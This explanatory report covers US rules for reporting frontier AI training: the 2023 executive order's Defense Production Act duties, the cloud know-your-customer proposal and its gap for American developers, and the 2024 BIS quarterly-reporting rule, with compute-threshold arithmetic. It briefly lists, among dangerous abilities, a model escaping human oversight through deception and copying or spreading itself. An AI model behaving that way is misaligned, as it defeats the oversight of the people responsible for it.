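# Defense Production Act reporting on frontier AI training, and whether it followed US developers abroad

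## Why did cloud know-your-customer rules leave American developers out?

On 30 October 2023 President Joe Biden signed an executive order on artificial intelligence, *Executive Order 14110* (2023). So that the US government would know when someone was training a very large AI model, he directed the Commerce Department to make the companies building such models report their own work under the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 statute that lets the president direct, fund and question industry for the national defense. He also directed it to write rules making American cloud companies, which rent out computing, identify their foreign customers and report when one of them trained a large model. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

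The know-your-customer rules for cloud companies, named after the checks that banks run on people who open accounts, had a large omission. Under them, an American company could rent an enormous amount of computing power and train a model of any size without appearing in any report. A few definitions and the statute behind the rules explain most of this omission.

### Training runs and rented machines

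An AI model of this kind is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine its output for a given input. In training, computers set the weights by repeatedly running data through the model, measuring the error in its output and adjusting the weights slightly. A training run is one such process from start to finish. Developers measure its size in operations, which are single steps of arithmetic such as one multiplication. The main threshold in the 2023 order was 10^26 operations, a one followed by 26 zeros.

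A run of that size needs thousands of specialized chips working on the same model at once, so developers use a computing cluster, a set of machines joined by fast networking. The 2023 order covered clusters in a single data center with links of over 100 gigabits per second and a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second. At that capacity, a cluster would need a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to perform 10^26 operations. In practice clusters run well below their theoretical maximum, and at a third of it the same run would take about five weeks.

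A developer can buy these machines or rent them. Renting raw computing power is called "infrastructure as a service", or IaaS. The provider keeps the hardware and supplies processing power, storage and network connections, while the customer chooses the software, including the operating system. Customers can share a machine with others or rent whole machines for their sole use, which suits a large training run better.

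Engineers in San Francisco can train a model on a cluster in Norway, or almost anywhere else. A single training run may therefore involve an American developer, a machine owner from a second country and a data center in a third. A government that wants to be told about the run has to decide which of these three to base its reporting requirement on.

### Duties tied to a person and duties tied to a place

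A person-based duty depends on who someone is and applies wherever they act. For example, a US citizen living in Lisbon must still file a US income tax return. A place-based duty depends on where an act or a machine is. A speed limit applies to every driver on the road, including tourists, but only while they are on it.

A requirement to report only on data centers inside the United States would not cover an American company's training run in Norway, while one that applied only to Americans would leave out a foreign company's run in Virginia.

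A rule can also combine the two tests. The cloud rules defined a "United States IaaS product" as any infrastructure-as-a-service product that a US person owns or that someone operates within US territory. A server hall in Singapore qualifies if an American company owns it, and one in Virginia qualifies even if its owner is Japanese. However, the duties fell on providers, for whom the rules used a different test.

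### From hackers' servers to AI training

The cloud rules began as a response to hacking, not to AI. Trump signed the original order, *Executive Order 13984* (2021), on 19 January 2021, the last full day of his first term. He wrote that foreign hackers were renting American servers for theft and attacks on infrastructure, then moving to other servers before investigators could get the records. Foreign resellers of American computing, he added, made the hackers even harder to trace. O'Brien (2021), in *Statement from National Security Advisor Robert C. O'Brien*, described the order as closing a "longstanding, critical, security loophole".

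Trump gave the Commerce Department 180 days to propose regulations requiring American cloud providers to verify the identity of any foreign person who obtained an account. Providers would have to keep records including the customer's name, address, means of payment, contact details and login IP addresses. Commerce also had to propose a procedure for restricting or cutting off accounts from particular countries or foreign persons where it found a pattern of abuse.

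Trump relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 statute that presidents mostly use for sanctions. A president may invoke it only after declaring a national emergency over a threat that comes wholly or largely from outside the United States. It then lets the president regulate dealings in property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. Trump used the emergency over malicious hacking that President Barack Obama had declared in April 2015.

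That statute is easy to apply to a foreign customer renting an American server but hard to apply when one American company rents from another, because then neither the threat nor the property interest is obviously foreign. Commerce would therefore have had trouble extending the same rules to domestic customers even if it had wanted to.

On 24 September 2021, after the 180-day deadline had passed, Commerce asked for preliminary comments. It received 21 and made no proposal until the 2023 order added a second purpose to the project.

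In section 4.2(c) of the 2023 order, Biden cited the same hacking emergency and gave Commerce 90 days to propose a further rule. It would require American providers to report whenever a foreign person transacted with them to train a large AI model with abilities that could help hackers. Foreign resellers would have to give the same information to their American provider, which would pass it on. In section 4.2(d), Biden gave Commerce 180 days to propose rules requiring American providers to ensure that their foreign resellers checked identities too. In section 4.2(e), he gave the department the powers of IEEPA for both tasks. The developers' own reports came under section 4.2(a), which rested on the DPA and did not depend on anyone being foreign.

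Commerce was to decide which models were large enough to need cloud reports. Until it did, Biden limited the reports to models that required more than 10^26 operations and were trained on a cluster of the size described above.

### What an American provider would have had to do

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls and industrial surveys, responded to both orders in a single document, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*. BIS published it on 29 January 2024 (89 FR 5698) and accepted comments until 29 April.

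This cloud proposal would have required every American provider of rented computing, including American resellers, to run a written customer identification program. Before opening an account, the provider would have had to use reasonable diligence to check whether the customer and all its "beneficial owners" were US persons, and could not simply have taken the customer's word. BIS defined a beneficial owner as an individual who has substantial control over the customer or holds at least 25 percent of it. If the customer and all its beneficial owners were US persons, nothing else in the rules would have applied to the account.

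If the customer or any beneficial owner was foreign, the provider would have to collect much the same details that Trump had listed in 2021. BIS left out national identification numbers because commenters had persuaded it that collecting them would be too burdensome. The provider would then have to verify the customer's identity, through documents or other means, until it reasonably believed it knew who the customer was. It would have to keep the records for at least two years after the account was closed or last used, and certify its program to Commerce every year. BIS expected the initial work to take about 274 hours at each of some 900 companies.

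A provider with a good program against abuse could apply for an exemption from the identity checks, but BIS offered no such exemption from the reports on AI training.

### What would have triggered a training report

Providers would have had to report any "covered transaction" of which they had "knowledge". BIS defined a covered transaction as a dealing "by, for, or on behalf of a foreign person" that results, or could result, in the training of a large AI model with worrying capabilities. It took its definition of knowledge from export control law, where the term includes being aware that something is highly probable and also covers people who deliberately avoid learning the facts. This broad definition matters because customers who rent computing control their own software, and the provider may see little more than that its machines are busy. Providers would also have had to describe the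 tools they used to detect large training runs in their annual certifications.

BIS gave four worked examples. In the simplest, a foreign corporation signs a contract to train a large model on an American provider's machines. In the second, an American company invests in a foreign one, partly in credits for the American company's computing, and must report if it has reason to believe the foreign company will spend the credits on a large model. In the third, an American company agrees to train a modest model for a foreign customer and must report when it becomes clear, partway through, that the model will exceed the reporting threshold. In the last, an American company trains a model on machines in someone else's building, and that company must report regardless of who owns the building.

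The provider had 15 calendar days to file. The report had to give the customer's identity and payment details, the estimated number of operations, the expected start and finish of the training run, and the main type of chip. It also had to explain how the weights would be protected against theft, and disclose any incident in the previous four years in which someone had obtained weights or source code without authorization.

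BIS's proposal specified what providers would have to report and when, but not how many operations a training run had to involve before it was reportable. BIS said it would publish the technical conditions later, in interpretive rules that it could update as the technology changed. In early 2024, providers had only Biden's interim threshold to go by.

Foreign resellers were a harder problem because American regulators can't easily reach many of them, so BIS worked through the American provider at the top of the chain. Each provider had to make sure that its foreign resellers ran their own identification programs, and had to produce a reseller's program within ten days if Commerce asked for it. A reseller had 15 days to tell its provider about a covered training run, and the provider had to forward the report within 30 days of the transaction. If a reseller failed to run a proper program and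 did not fix the problem, the provider had to end the relationship within 30 days of learning this. If a reseller neglected the training reports, the provider had to suspend service.

The rules carried IEEPA's penalties. A company that broke them risked a civil fine of $250,000 per violation, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction if that was more. Willful violations carried criminal fines of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison.

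### Why the American developer drops out

Each of these reports is required only if there is a foreign person on the customer's side. BIS took its definition of a foreign person from the 2021 order: any person who is not a US person. US persons are citizens, lawful permanent residents, entities organized under American law "(including foreign branches)", and any person located in the United States.

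A developer incorporated in Delaware is organized under American law, so it is a US person and cannot be a foreign person. When it rents a cluster from an American provider for its own model, no foreign person is party to the deal, so there is no covered transaction and the provider has nothing to report, whatever the model's size. In BIS's own example of the investment paid in computing credits, the duty to report would disappear if the foreign company were American and nothing else changed.

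The location of the machines makes no difference either. According to *The long arm of US AI regulation reaches through the cloud*, a commentary from an Australian law firm, the proposal covers a foreign customer of an American provider even when the training happens outside the United States. By the same logic, it doesn't cover an American customer, even one that rents a cluster abroad.

The definition counts even a French student renting servers from a room in Boston as a US person, because its last part depends on where someone is. Under the 25 percent test, an American start-up with one large foreign shareholder would have gone through the identity checks, even though the start-up itself was a US person. Whether its training runs would also have been reportable is less clear. The trigger covers transactions by, for or on behalf of a foreign person, which seems to leave the start-up out,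 but the reporting form has a space for the "foreign beneficial owner of the customer". BIS gave no example that settles the question. The uncertainty affects only American developers with large individual foreign owners.

### Why the foreign cloud owed nothing

The rules also left out foreign cloud companies, because only a "U.S. IaaS provider", defined as any US person that offers infrastructure as a service, had to identify customers and file reports. A company organized under French law that runs a data center near Paris is not a US person, so it had no duty to report any customer, American or foreign, to the US government. BIS added that even a foreign subsidiary of an American provider, meaning a separate company formed under foreign law, would not count as a U.S. IaaS provider. A foreign cloud company could come under the rules only by reselling American computing, and then only through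 its American supplier and only for its foreign customers.

The rules would therefore have produced a report only when a foreign developer used an American cloud. They would not have covered foreign developers on foreign clouds or American developers on any cloud. Developers that owned their clusters would also have gone unreported, whatever their nationality, because they had no cloud provider to file a report.

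The rules also left a gap for foreign developers, who could use non-American clouds instead. Some of those who commented in 2021 had warned that the threat of restrictions on foreign accounts would drive foreign customers to those clouds. In *Comment on BIS Request for Comment*, Feldgoise and Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology supported the identity checks as an important step, but advised BIS to delay the monitoring of AI training until allied countries had agreed to adopt matching rules. That would have narrowed the gap for foreign developers, but the rules still wouldn't have covered American developers on American clouds unless BIS had also dropped the test of who counts as foreign.

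### A proposal that never took effect

The cloud proposal does not seem to have become law. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, lists it as proposed and not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025. No final rule or notice of withdrawal has come to light since then. As of December 2026, the proposal is most likely dormant, having never taken effect and perhaps never been formally withdrawn.

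The instruction to propose reports on AI training came from the 2023 order and lost its force when that order was revoked in January 2025. The revocation did not affect the instruction to propose identity checks, which came from Trump's own 2021 order. Commerce could in principle still finish the identity checks under the 2021 order and leave the AI reports out of the proposed rule.

The government has meanwhile used its export control powers, which are separate from the 2024 proposal, to limit foreign use of rented computing. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put an interim final rule into force on 19 November 2026. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), BIS described the aim as preventing customers from getting around chip restrictions through data centers in third countries. A supplier now needs a license to send advanced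 chips anywhere in the world if it knows that they will go into a data center providing significant computing to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

This rule applies to the chip, so it can affect a foreign cloud that the 2024 proposal would not have covered, but it still depends on who the foreign customer is. BIS also added license requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempted qualifying users headquartered in the United States if the supplier reports the transaction. That report covers the delivery of the chips and need not include what the American company trains on them.

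### The run that no cloud company would report

Suppose an American developer trains its next model in Norway. If it rents from an American provider, that provider is serving an American customer from a foreign data center and would have owed no report under the 2024 proposal. If it rents from a Norwegian company, the provider falls outside the rules, and if it builds its own cluster, there is no provider to report the training.

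A reporting duty on the developer itself would not depend on any of this. The developer is an American company in all three cases, and it knows about the training run before any cloud provider does, often before it has chosen a site. It also knows things a cloud provider can't easily find out, such as what the finished model can do and how it performed in safety tests. The US government could ask the developer directly if a statute other than IEEPA gave it the power to question a domestic company about its own work.

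## What did the 2023 order make developers and cluster owners report?

In section 4.2(a) of the 2023 order, Biden gave the Commerce Department 90 days, until 28 January 2024, to start requiring reports from companies building very powerful models and from anyone who held a very large computing cluster. The stated aim was to make sure, and to check, that the country would always have safe and dependable AI, including for national defense.

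Biden addressed this instruction to the Secretary of Commerce, so a company did not have to report anything until the department asked. Companies did not need permission to train. Section 4.2(a) entitled the government to information about a training run but gave it no power to delay or stop one.

### Which models counted

Developers had to report on what Biden called dual-use foundation models. Under the order's definition in the Federal Register, a developer trains such a model on broad data, generally by self-supervision, in which the model learns to predict missing parts of the data without human labels. The model has at least tens of billions of parameters, which include its weights, and is useful in a wide range of contexts. It also performs very well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or someone could easily modify it to do so.

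Biden's examples of such tasks were making it much easier for non-experts to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automatically finding and exploiting software flaws across a wide range of targets, and escaping human oversight through deception. A model with such an ability met the definition even if it had safeguards against dangerous requests.

A developer often can't know what a model will be able to do until training is over. Biden wanted reports before then, so he extended the duty to "potential" dual-use foundation models and to companies "demonstrating an intent to develop" them. He did not explain what would demonstrate intent. A large chip order or a promise to investors might have been enough. Commerce needed a test that a company could apply before training, and the number of training operations provided one.

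### What a developer had to report

A developer first had to report any current or planned activities related to training, developing or producing a dual-use foundation model, including the physical and digital security around the training process. Tampering with training can alter the finished model in ways that are hard to detect, so Biden asked specifically about protections against "sophisticated threats".

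The company also had to report who owned the weights, who possessed them and how it protected them. Ownership and possession can differ, for example when a developer keeps its weights on a cloud company's machines. Protection matters because a thief who copies the weights gets the model without repeating the training.

Last, companies had to report the results of red-team tests, in which people deliberately look for flaws and dangerous abilities in a model. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency, had 270 days, until late July 2024, to write guidance on these tests. Until the guidance existed, companies had to report any red-team tests they had done on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and the model's ability to copy or spread itself. They also had to describe what they had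 done in response to make the model safer.

The interim wording covered tests "that the company has conducted", so companies had to share test results but did not have to run tests. A company that had never tested whether its model could help with biological weapons would only have had to say so.

The order called for this information "on an ongoing basis", so one report at the start of a project would not have been enough. It explicitly asked only cluster owners for locations, though a developer's description of the physical security at a site would probably have revealed where it trained.

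### What a cluster owner had to report

The duty to report clusters covered a wider group than the duty on developers. It applied to "companies, individuals, or other organizations or entities" that acquired, developed or possessed a potential large-scale computing cluster. A university with a large enough cluster would have had to report it even if the university had never trained a language model.

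Cluster owners' reports were much simpler than developers'. An owner had to disclose the cluster's existence, location and total computing power. It did not have to say who was using the cluster or what for, even if it rented the machines to customers. Officials could learn from a cluster report that someone in a certain place was able to train a very large model, but they needed the developer's report to learn whether anyone was doing so.

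Officials could also check the two reports against each other. If a company reported a huge training run, they could look for a cluster capable of it, and if a huge cluster had no reported training, they might have asked why. This would have worked less well if the government could not make either the developer or the cluster owner report.

### Companies of any nationality

Biden did not limit either duty to American companies or to machines on American soil. Section 4.2(a) refers only to "companies". The drafters did specify nationality in section 4.2(c), on cloud reports, which refers to "United States" providers and a "foreign person". The requirement to report a cluster's location also suggests that they saw location as a detail to collect, not as a condition for reporting the cluster.

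Read literally, the order would have required a Chinese company training a model in Hangzhou to report to the US government, though presumably nobody expected it to. An executive order can't go beyond the statute that authorizes it, so the limits on the duty had to come from the DPA and from whatever Commerce did to carry out the order. The order's text allowed for a duty that applied to American developers training abroad, but it did not settle whether they had one.

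### The interim thresholds

In section 4.2(b), Biden told Commerce to define which models and clusters were large enough to report, after consulting the State, Defense and Energy Departments and the Director of National Intelligence. Commerce was then to update these technical conditions regularly. In the meantime the following thresholds applied:

- For most models, the threshold was more than 10^26 operations in training.
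- For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as the sequences of genes or proteins, it was more than 10^23 operations.
- For clusters, it was the size already described, a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second in a single data center with fast links.

The biological threshold is a thousand times lower than the general one. Biden gave no reason, but a protein model much smaller than a leading chatbot can be useful to someone designing a pathogen. It is less clear how this threshold fits the definition of a dual-use foundation model, since a model that handles only protein sequences is arguably not useful in a wide range of contexts.

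Machines in a cluster could be connected indirectly. If one had a fast link to a second, and the second to a third, all three belonged to the same cluster. But the machines had to be in one data center, so a company that split its chips between two sites could have stayed under the threshold at each. BIS later proposed changes to the cluster test.

The developer's threshold was the total number of operations, regardless of where the machines were, so a company could not have avoided reporting a model by splitting the chips across sites. Cloud reports also depended on a single cluster of the specified size, so a developer could have had to report a model trained across several smaller data centers when a cloud provider did not, even if the customer was foreign.

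### How large is a model of 10^26 operations?

Developers often estimate the operations in a training run with a simple formula:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a piece of text, usually a word or part of one. For each token, the computers do about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to calculate the model's output. They do about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter, which gives the six in the formula.

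Training a model with a trillion parameters (10^12) on 17 trillion tokens (1.7 × 10^13) takes 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13, or about 1.02 × 10^26 operations, which is just over the threshold. A model with 20 billion parameters, near the bottom of "tens of billions", would need more than 800 trillion tokens to reach it. The definition's parameter minimum therefore made little difference for general models, because almost any model trained with more than 10^26 operations would be far larger than that anyway.

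Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token. For these models, the formula uses the number of active parameters, which can be a small fraction of the total.

The formula covers pretraining, the main phase of training on text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the computers adjust its weights to make successful attempts more likely. Biden did not specify whether operations in these later phases counted. *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) notes that California's later law on frontier models does count them. The order's definition of an operation also included any "assignment", which means storing a value. Developers usually count only arithmetic, so a very literal reading would have produced a higher total.

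### How many chips make a reportable cluster?

Clusters fall short of their theoretical maximum because chips spend much of a training run waiting for data or for each other. At 40 percent of that maximum, a cluster just large enough to report would take 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days, to reach 10^26 operations, the threshold for reporting a model.

A cluster with a quarter of the threshold capacity could complete the same training run in just under four months. The developer would then have to report on the model, but the cluster's owner would not have to report the cluster.

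Converting 10^20 operations per second into a number of chips is harder because a chip's speed depends on how it stores numbers. A 16-bit number is more precise than an 8-bit one, but chips can process 8-bit numbers faster. Nvidia rates its H100, the leading training chip when Biden signed the order, at roughly 10^15 operations per second with 16-bit numbers and twice that with 8-bit numbers. Its newer Rubin chip performs about 4 × 10^15 operations per second with 16-bit numbers. Vladimir Nesov, in a comment on the LessWrong thread *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), says Rubin is 4.4 times as fast with 8-bit numbers.

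Chips needed for 10^20 operations per second:

| Chip | With 16-bit numbers | With 8-bit numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 100,000 | 50,000 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 25,000 | about 5,700 |

The order's definitions cover integer and floating-point operations (the second kind handles decimals) but do not mention the number of bits. A cluster of 60,000 H100s would have been over the threshold by the 8-bit figure and well under it by the 16-bit one. The words "theoretical maximum" favor the 8-bit figure, which is higher, at least if developers can use that format for training. Nvidia also advertises speeds double these for calculations that skip certain zeros, a shortcut developers rarely use in training. At those speeds, 25,000 H100s would have been enough to reach the threshold.

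The number format matters much less for the threshold on models. An 8-bit multiplication and a 16-bit multiplication each count as one operation, so a developer that switches from 16-bit to 8-bit finishes training sooner but uses about the same total number of operations.

The largest data centers now far exceed the cluster threshold. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, lists the largest known one, which Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, as equivalent to roughly 700,000 H100s. If it ran as one cluster at 40 percent of its maximum speed for 16-bit arithmetic, it could do 10^26 operations in about four days.

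### The 2024 survey

Commerce met its 90-day deadline two days early, on 26 January 2024, by sending a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning potential dual-use foundation models. MeriTalk, a publication on government technology, describes the survey as a pilot by BIS for the rule it proposed in September.

The White House announced that same month that Commerce had begun requiring companies to report on the most powerful models and large clusters, including the results of safety tests. According to Mondaq's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting*, this apparently referred to the survey. The announcement did not show what information the government had received. At least some companies seem to have answered, because the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers* explains that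 those that had completed the survey would have to submit quarterly updates under the proposed rule.

The recipients' names and answers do not appear to be public, and the DPA restricts the release of confidential information that companies provide, so it is hard to tell how much the government learned. It is also unclear whether the survey went to companies that owned large clusters but did not develop models.

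The mention of safety tests is puzzling, because no publicly known model had passed 10^26 operations by January 2024. Perhaps Commerce also asked about smaller or unreleased models. Or the White House may have been describing what companies would have to report once they had safety test results.

A survey like this could reach only companies that Commerce already knew to ask, so it would cover a famous laboratory but miss a company that had kept its plans quiet. A single survey also could not provide the ongoing reports Biden had asked for, so Commerce needed either repeated surveys or a standing rule.

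### How many models have crossed the threshold?

When Biden signed the order, no model was known to exceed 10^26 operations. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, used about 2.1 × 10^25, or a fifth of the threshold. The duty was aimed at the next generation of models, so at first its most important part was the requirement to report planned training.

Grok-3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, was the first model to pass 10^26 operations in the data behind Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). It came out in February 2025, the month after Trump revoked the order. Epoch AI estimates that training it took 4.6 × 10^26 operations. A cluster at the order's threshold, running at 40 percent of its maximum speed, would have needed more than four months to do that. Even with a larger cluster, xAI probably did much of the training while the order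 was still in force.

By June 2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 models that used at least 10^25 operations. It had estimates above 10^26 for only two of them, Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and labeled the Claude estimate speculative. It gave no figure for several others, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. When a developer publishes too little, Epoch AI often infers the number of operations from the model's test scores. When it tried this method on models with known totals, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. An error that large would be enough to put GPT-4.5, estimated at 6.4 × 10^25 operations, over the 10^26 threshold.

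Larger models have followed. Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 operations. *AI Loops 101* (Parekh, 2026) cites a New York Times figure of nearly 10^27 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

There does not seem to be a complete count of models trained with more than 10^26 operations as of December 2026. The closest thing is a May 2025 projection by Epoch AI, which extrapolated trends in spending, chip performance and the number of models released. Epoch expected around 30 notable models above that threshold by the start of 2027, with about 10 in a conservative scenario and 80 in an aggressive one. It counted a base model and the later versions built on it as one model.

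Recent news from Anthropic is a reason to lean toward the lower end. Most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, including some that set performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed this and credits rapid progress in algorithms. backslashN adds that the figure includes reinforcement learning.

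The disclosure also showed that an informed outsider's estimate can be far off. Nesov had guessed that models in the Claude Opus 4 series had 650 billion active parameters and were trained on 120 tokens per active parameter, which the formula above converts to about 3 × 10^26 operations. He now guesses 450 billion active parameters and 60 tokens per parameter, or about 7 × 10^25 operations. The 2023 order would have required a developer to report a model of the first size but not the second, and only Anthropic knows which guess is closer.

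If the order's interim threshold were still in force, it would miss many of the leading Claude models of 2026. backslashN thinks this is a problem for any plan that relies on monitoring computing power. Nesov is less worried, and thinks the severity of the problem depends on how much computing the most dangerous abilities require. He suggests that training Anthropic's more powerful Claude Fable 5 may have taken 3 × 10^26 operations, and that newer methods could cut this by about a factor of three. Repeating the training would then take roughly 10^26 operations, right at the threshold.

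The threshold could also become too broad. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 81 models above 10^26 by the end of 2028, and Epoch AI expects more than 200 by the start of 2030. Many of them would by then be well behind the leading models. Biden had provided for this by telling Commerce to keep the technical conditions up to date, and the Department of Commerce (2024) wrote in its proposed rule that it expected to update them as the technology advanced.

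## How would the 2024 proposed rule have worked?

Under the existing rules for industrial surveys, a company had nothing to report until BIS sent it a survey, as the law firm Winston & Strawn explained in *Commerce Prepares for an AI Warfare Future with Quarterly Reports* (2024). On 11 September 2024 BIS proposed adding section 702.7, which would have required companies to report every quarter, without waiting for a survey, if they were training a very large model or acquiring a very large cluster, or planned to do either within six months. It would have applied to "covered U.S. persons", mainly American citizens, residents and companies.

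### What a company had to notify

Under the proposed rule (Federal Register, 2024), two "applicable activities" would have triggered a notice. One was conducting a training run of more than 10^26 operations. The other was "acquiring, developing, or coming into possession of" a cluster with a theoretical maximum above 10^20 operations per second. The company would have sent its notice to a dedicated BIS email address.

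The trigger for notifying BIS would have covered a training run for "any AI model", so a company couldn't have skipped the notice because it thought its model was harmless. The definition of a dual-use foundation model would have mattered only later, when BIS asked the company questions.

The law firm Steptoe read the proposal as allowing companies to file a fairly general first notice and give the details later, when answering BIS's questions. It also pointed out that BIS could only collect information, not order a company to take safety measures.

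### One company from first notice to last

This example assumes that the rule took effect at the start of 2025 and that Larkfield, an invented company in California, planned to train a model with 3 × 10^26 operations between June and September. The dates on which BIS writes to Larkfield are also invented, because BIS set no deadlines for itself.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 15 April 2025 | Larkfield sends its first notice, covering plans up to 15 October |
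| 25 April | BIS sends questions |
| 25 May | Larkfield's answers are due (30 days) |
| 2 June | BIS tells Larkfield that its answers are incomplete |
| 16 June | Larkfield's corrected answers are due (14 days) |
| 20 June | BIS asks for clarification |
| 27 June | Larkfield's clarifications are due (7 days) |
| 15 July | Larkfield sends a second notice, with training under way |
| 15 October | Larkfield sends a third notice, with training finished |
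| 15 January 2026 | Larkfield sends its first statement of no activity |
| 15 July 2027 | Larkfield sends its seventh and last statement |

Larkfield would have sent ten quarterly emails over 27 months for a training run of about four months. The July and October notices would each have led to another set of questions. If Larkfield had begun a second large run in 2026, it would have had to restart its count of seven statements.

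BIS's questions had to cover the order's three topics: training, weights and red-team tests. BIS added a fourth topic, "other information" about safety, reliability or national security risks, and wrote that its questions "may not be limited to" these topics. *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date* (Bullock, 2024) describes these powers as extremely broad and flexible. BIS could have changed its questions as the technology changed, without writing a new rule.

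If Larkfield's corrected answers were still incomplete, it would have had another 14 days, and so on until BIS was satisfied. Larkfield could have asked for more time to answer the clarifying questions, but the proposed rule included no such extension for the original 30 days.

BIS was less clear about what Larkfield would have had to report after training ended. Under the regulation, a company would have used the seven statements to confirm that it had no applicable activities. But in its introduction to the regulation, BIS described them as confirming that nothing in the last report had changed. If Larkfield had run a new red-team test in March 2026 and found a dangerous ability, it could have stated under the regulation that it had no applicable activities, though the introduction suggests that it should have reported the result.

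Clusters raised a similar problem. The 2023 order covered anyone who acquired, developed or possessed one, but "coming into possession" happens only once. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), a business lobby, asked whether companies had to keep reporting the same cluster. CCIA (2024), a trade association for computer and internet companies, proposed that owners only confirm that the cluster was still running. BIS had already promised a "simple notification" for companies with no changes, but only in its introduction to the proposed rule.

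A company that ignored the rule would have risked a legal order to hand over the information, and potentially a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison, according to the law firm Mayer Brown. The proposed cloud rules allowed larger civil fines, of up to $250,000 per violation and more for large transactions. A company able to train a model of this size could easily pay $10,000, so the threat of prison would have been the stronger deterrent.

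### What BIS changed from the order

BIS kept Biden's figure of 10^26 operations for general models. It left biological models, which had a lower threshold of 10^23, to a separate survey and gave no date for it. A company training a protein model with 10^24 operations would therefore not have had to notify BIS under section 702.7.

BIS changed the definition of a cluster more, raising the minimum networking speed from 100 to 300 gigabits per second without explaining why. Developers commonly connect H100 chips at 400 gigabits per second, so the change probably made little difference to the most important clusters.

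BIS also left out the order's requirement that the machines be in a single data center. Instead, they had to be connected by "data center networking" of the required speed. Two neighboring buildings with a fast enough link might then have counted as one cluster, which would have made it harder to stay under the threshold by splitting chips between buildings. But a company could have argued that "data center networking" means the network inside one data center, in which case leaving out the requirement would have made little difference.

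BIS also clarified the arithmetic with two additions. It measured a cluster's speed "without sparsity", which excludes the doubled speeds that chipmakers advertise for calculations that skip zeros, so 25,000 H100s would no longer have been enough. It still did not specify a number format, so the minimum would have been either 50,000 or 100,000, depending on the format. BIS also counted a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations, as developers do when they estimate six operations per parameter per token.

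### Adding up a run in stages

The order did not specify whether training after the main phase counted toward the threshold. BIS defined training as "any process by which an AI model learns from data using computing power". It included fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, and gave the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings guide the training.

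BIS did not explain whether to add a model's training stages together. If a developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations for pretraining and another 5 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, the total is 1.3 × 10^26, which is over the threshold. If each stage counts as a separate training run, neither is reportable. Biden's interim threshold applied to the total for a model, while BIS's applied to a "training run", so the proposal would have covered fewer models than the order if stages were counted separately.

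The broad reading also has a problem, because counting operations from a model's earlier training would make companies report fairly modest projects. A company would have to notify BIS if it took a model that someone else trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and fine-tuned it with a hundredth of that amount. BIS gave no example of either kind.

The proposed rule also did not mention training across several sites. As with the order, the natural reading is that a developer adds up all the operations in the run, wherever the machines are. It is less clear what two companies would have done if each had carried out half of a joint run.

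CCIA complained that the definition of training was unclear and asked for a list of activities that companies need not report. The proposal's only guidance on counting operations was the note about multiplications and additions. CCIA and SIIA (2024), which represents software and information companies, both wanted BIS to adopt a common counting method. They recommended principles that members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had agreed on after the January survey.

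### BIS's estimate of the work

BIS took public comments until 11 October 2024 under docket number BIS-2024-0047. An agency normally answers comments in its final rule, but BIS did not issue one, so its side of these arguments comes from the proposal.

BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them well-resourced technology companies. It expected them to spend a total of 5,000 hours a year on reporting. For 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or 83 hours a quarter.

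CCIA, SIIA and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce thought the estimate was far too low, though none offered another number. The Chamber said a report would need staff from many teams, including those who run the computers, test the models and forecast customers' computing needs. It also took 333 hours as the most that BIS expected of any company, but the average would be higher if fewer companies had to report. With only five companies, 5,000 hours would come to 1,000 hours each.

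In its *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024), the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that supported the rule, called reporting costs minimal next to training costs. A rough calculation supports this. A training run of 10^26 operations on H100 chips at 40 percent of their 16-bit speed takes about 70 million chip-hours, which costs $140 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. If the reports took 1,000 hours of staff time at an assumed $300 an hour, they would add $300,000, or about 0.2 percent.

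SIIA also worried about start-ups. BIS had concluded that the rule would not significantly affect small companies because they rarely have access to so much computing power, and judging by the figures above, it was probably right.

The Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024), a libertarian group, wanted BIS to withdraw the whole proposal. It disputed BIS's legal power and argued that the red tape would deter innovation and that the reporting would go on indefinitely. A company that gave up large training runs could have stopped reporting after its seven statements, but a leading developer would have had to report for as long as it kept training large models.

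### How often to report

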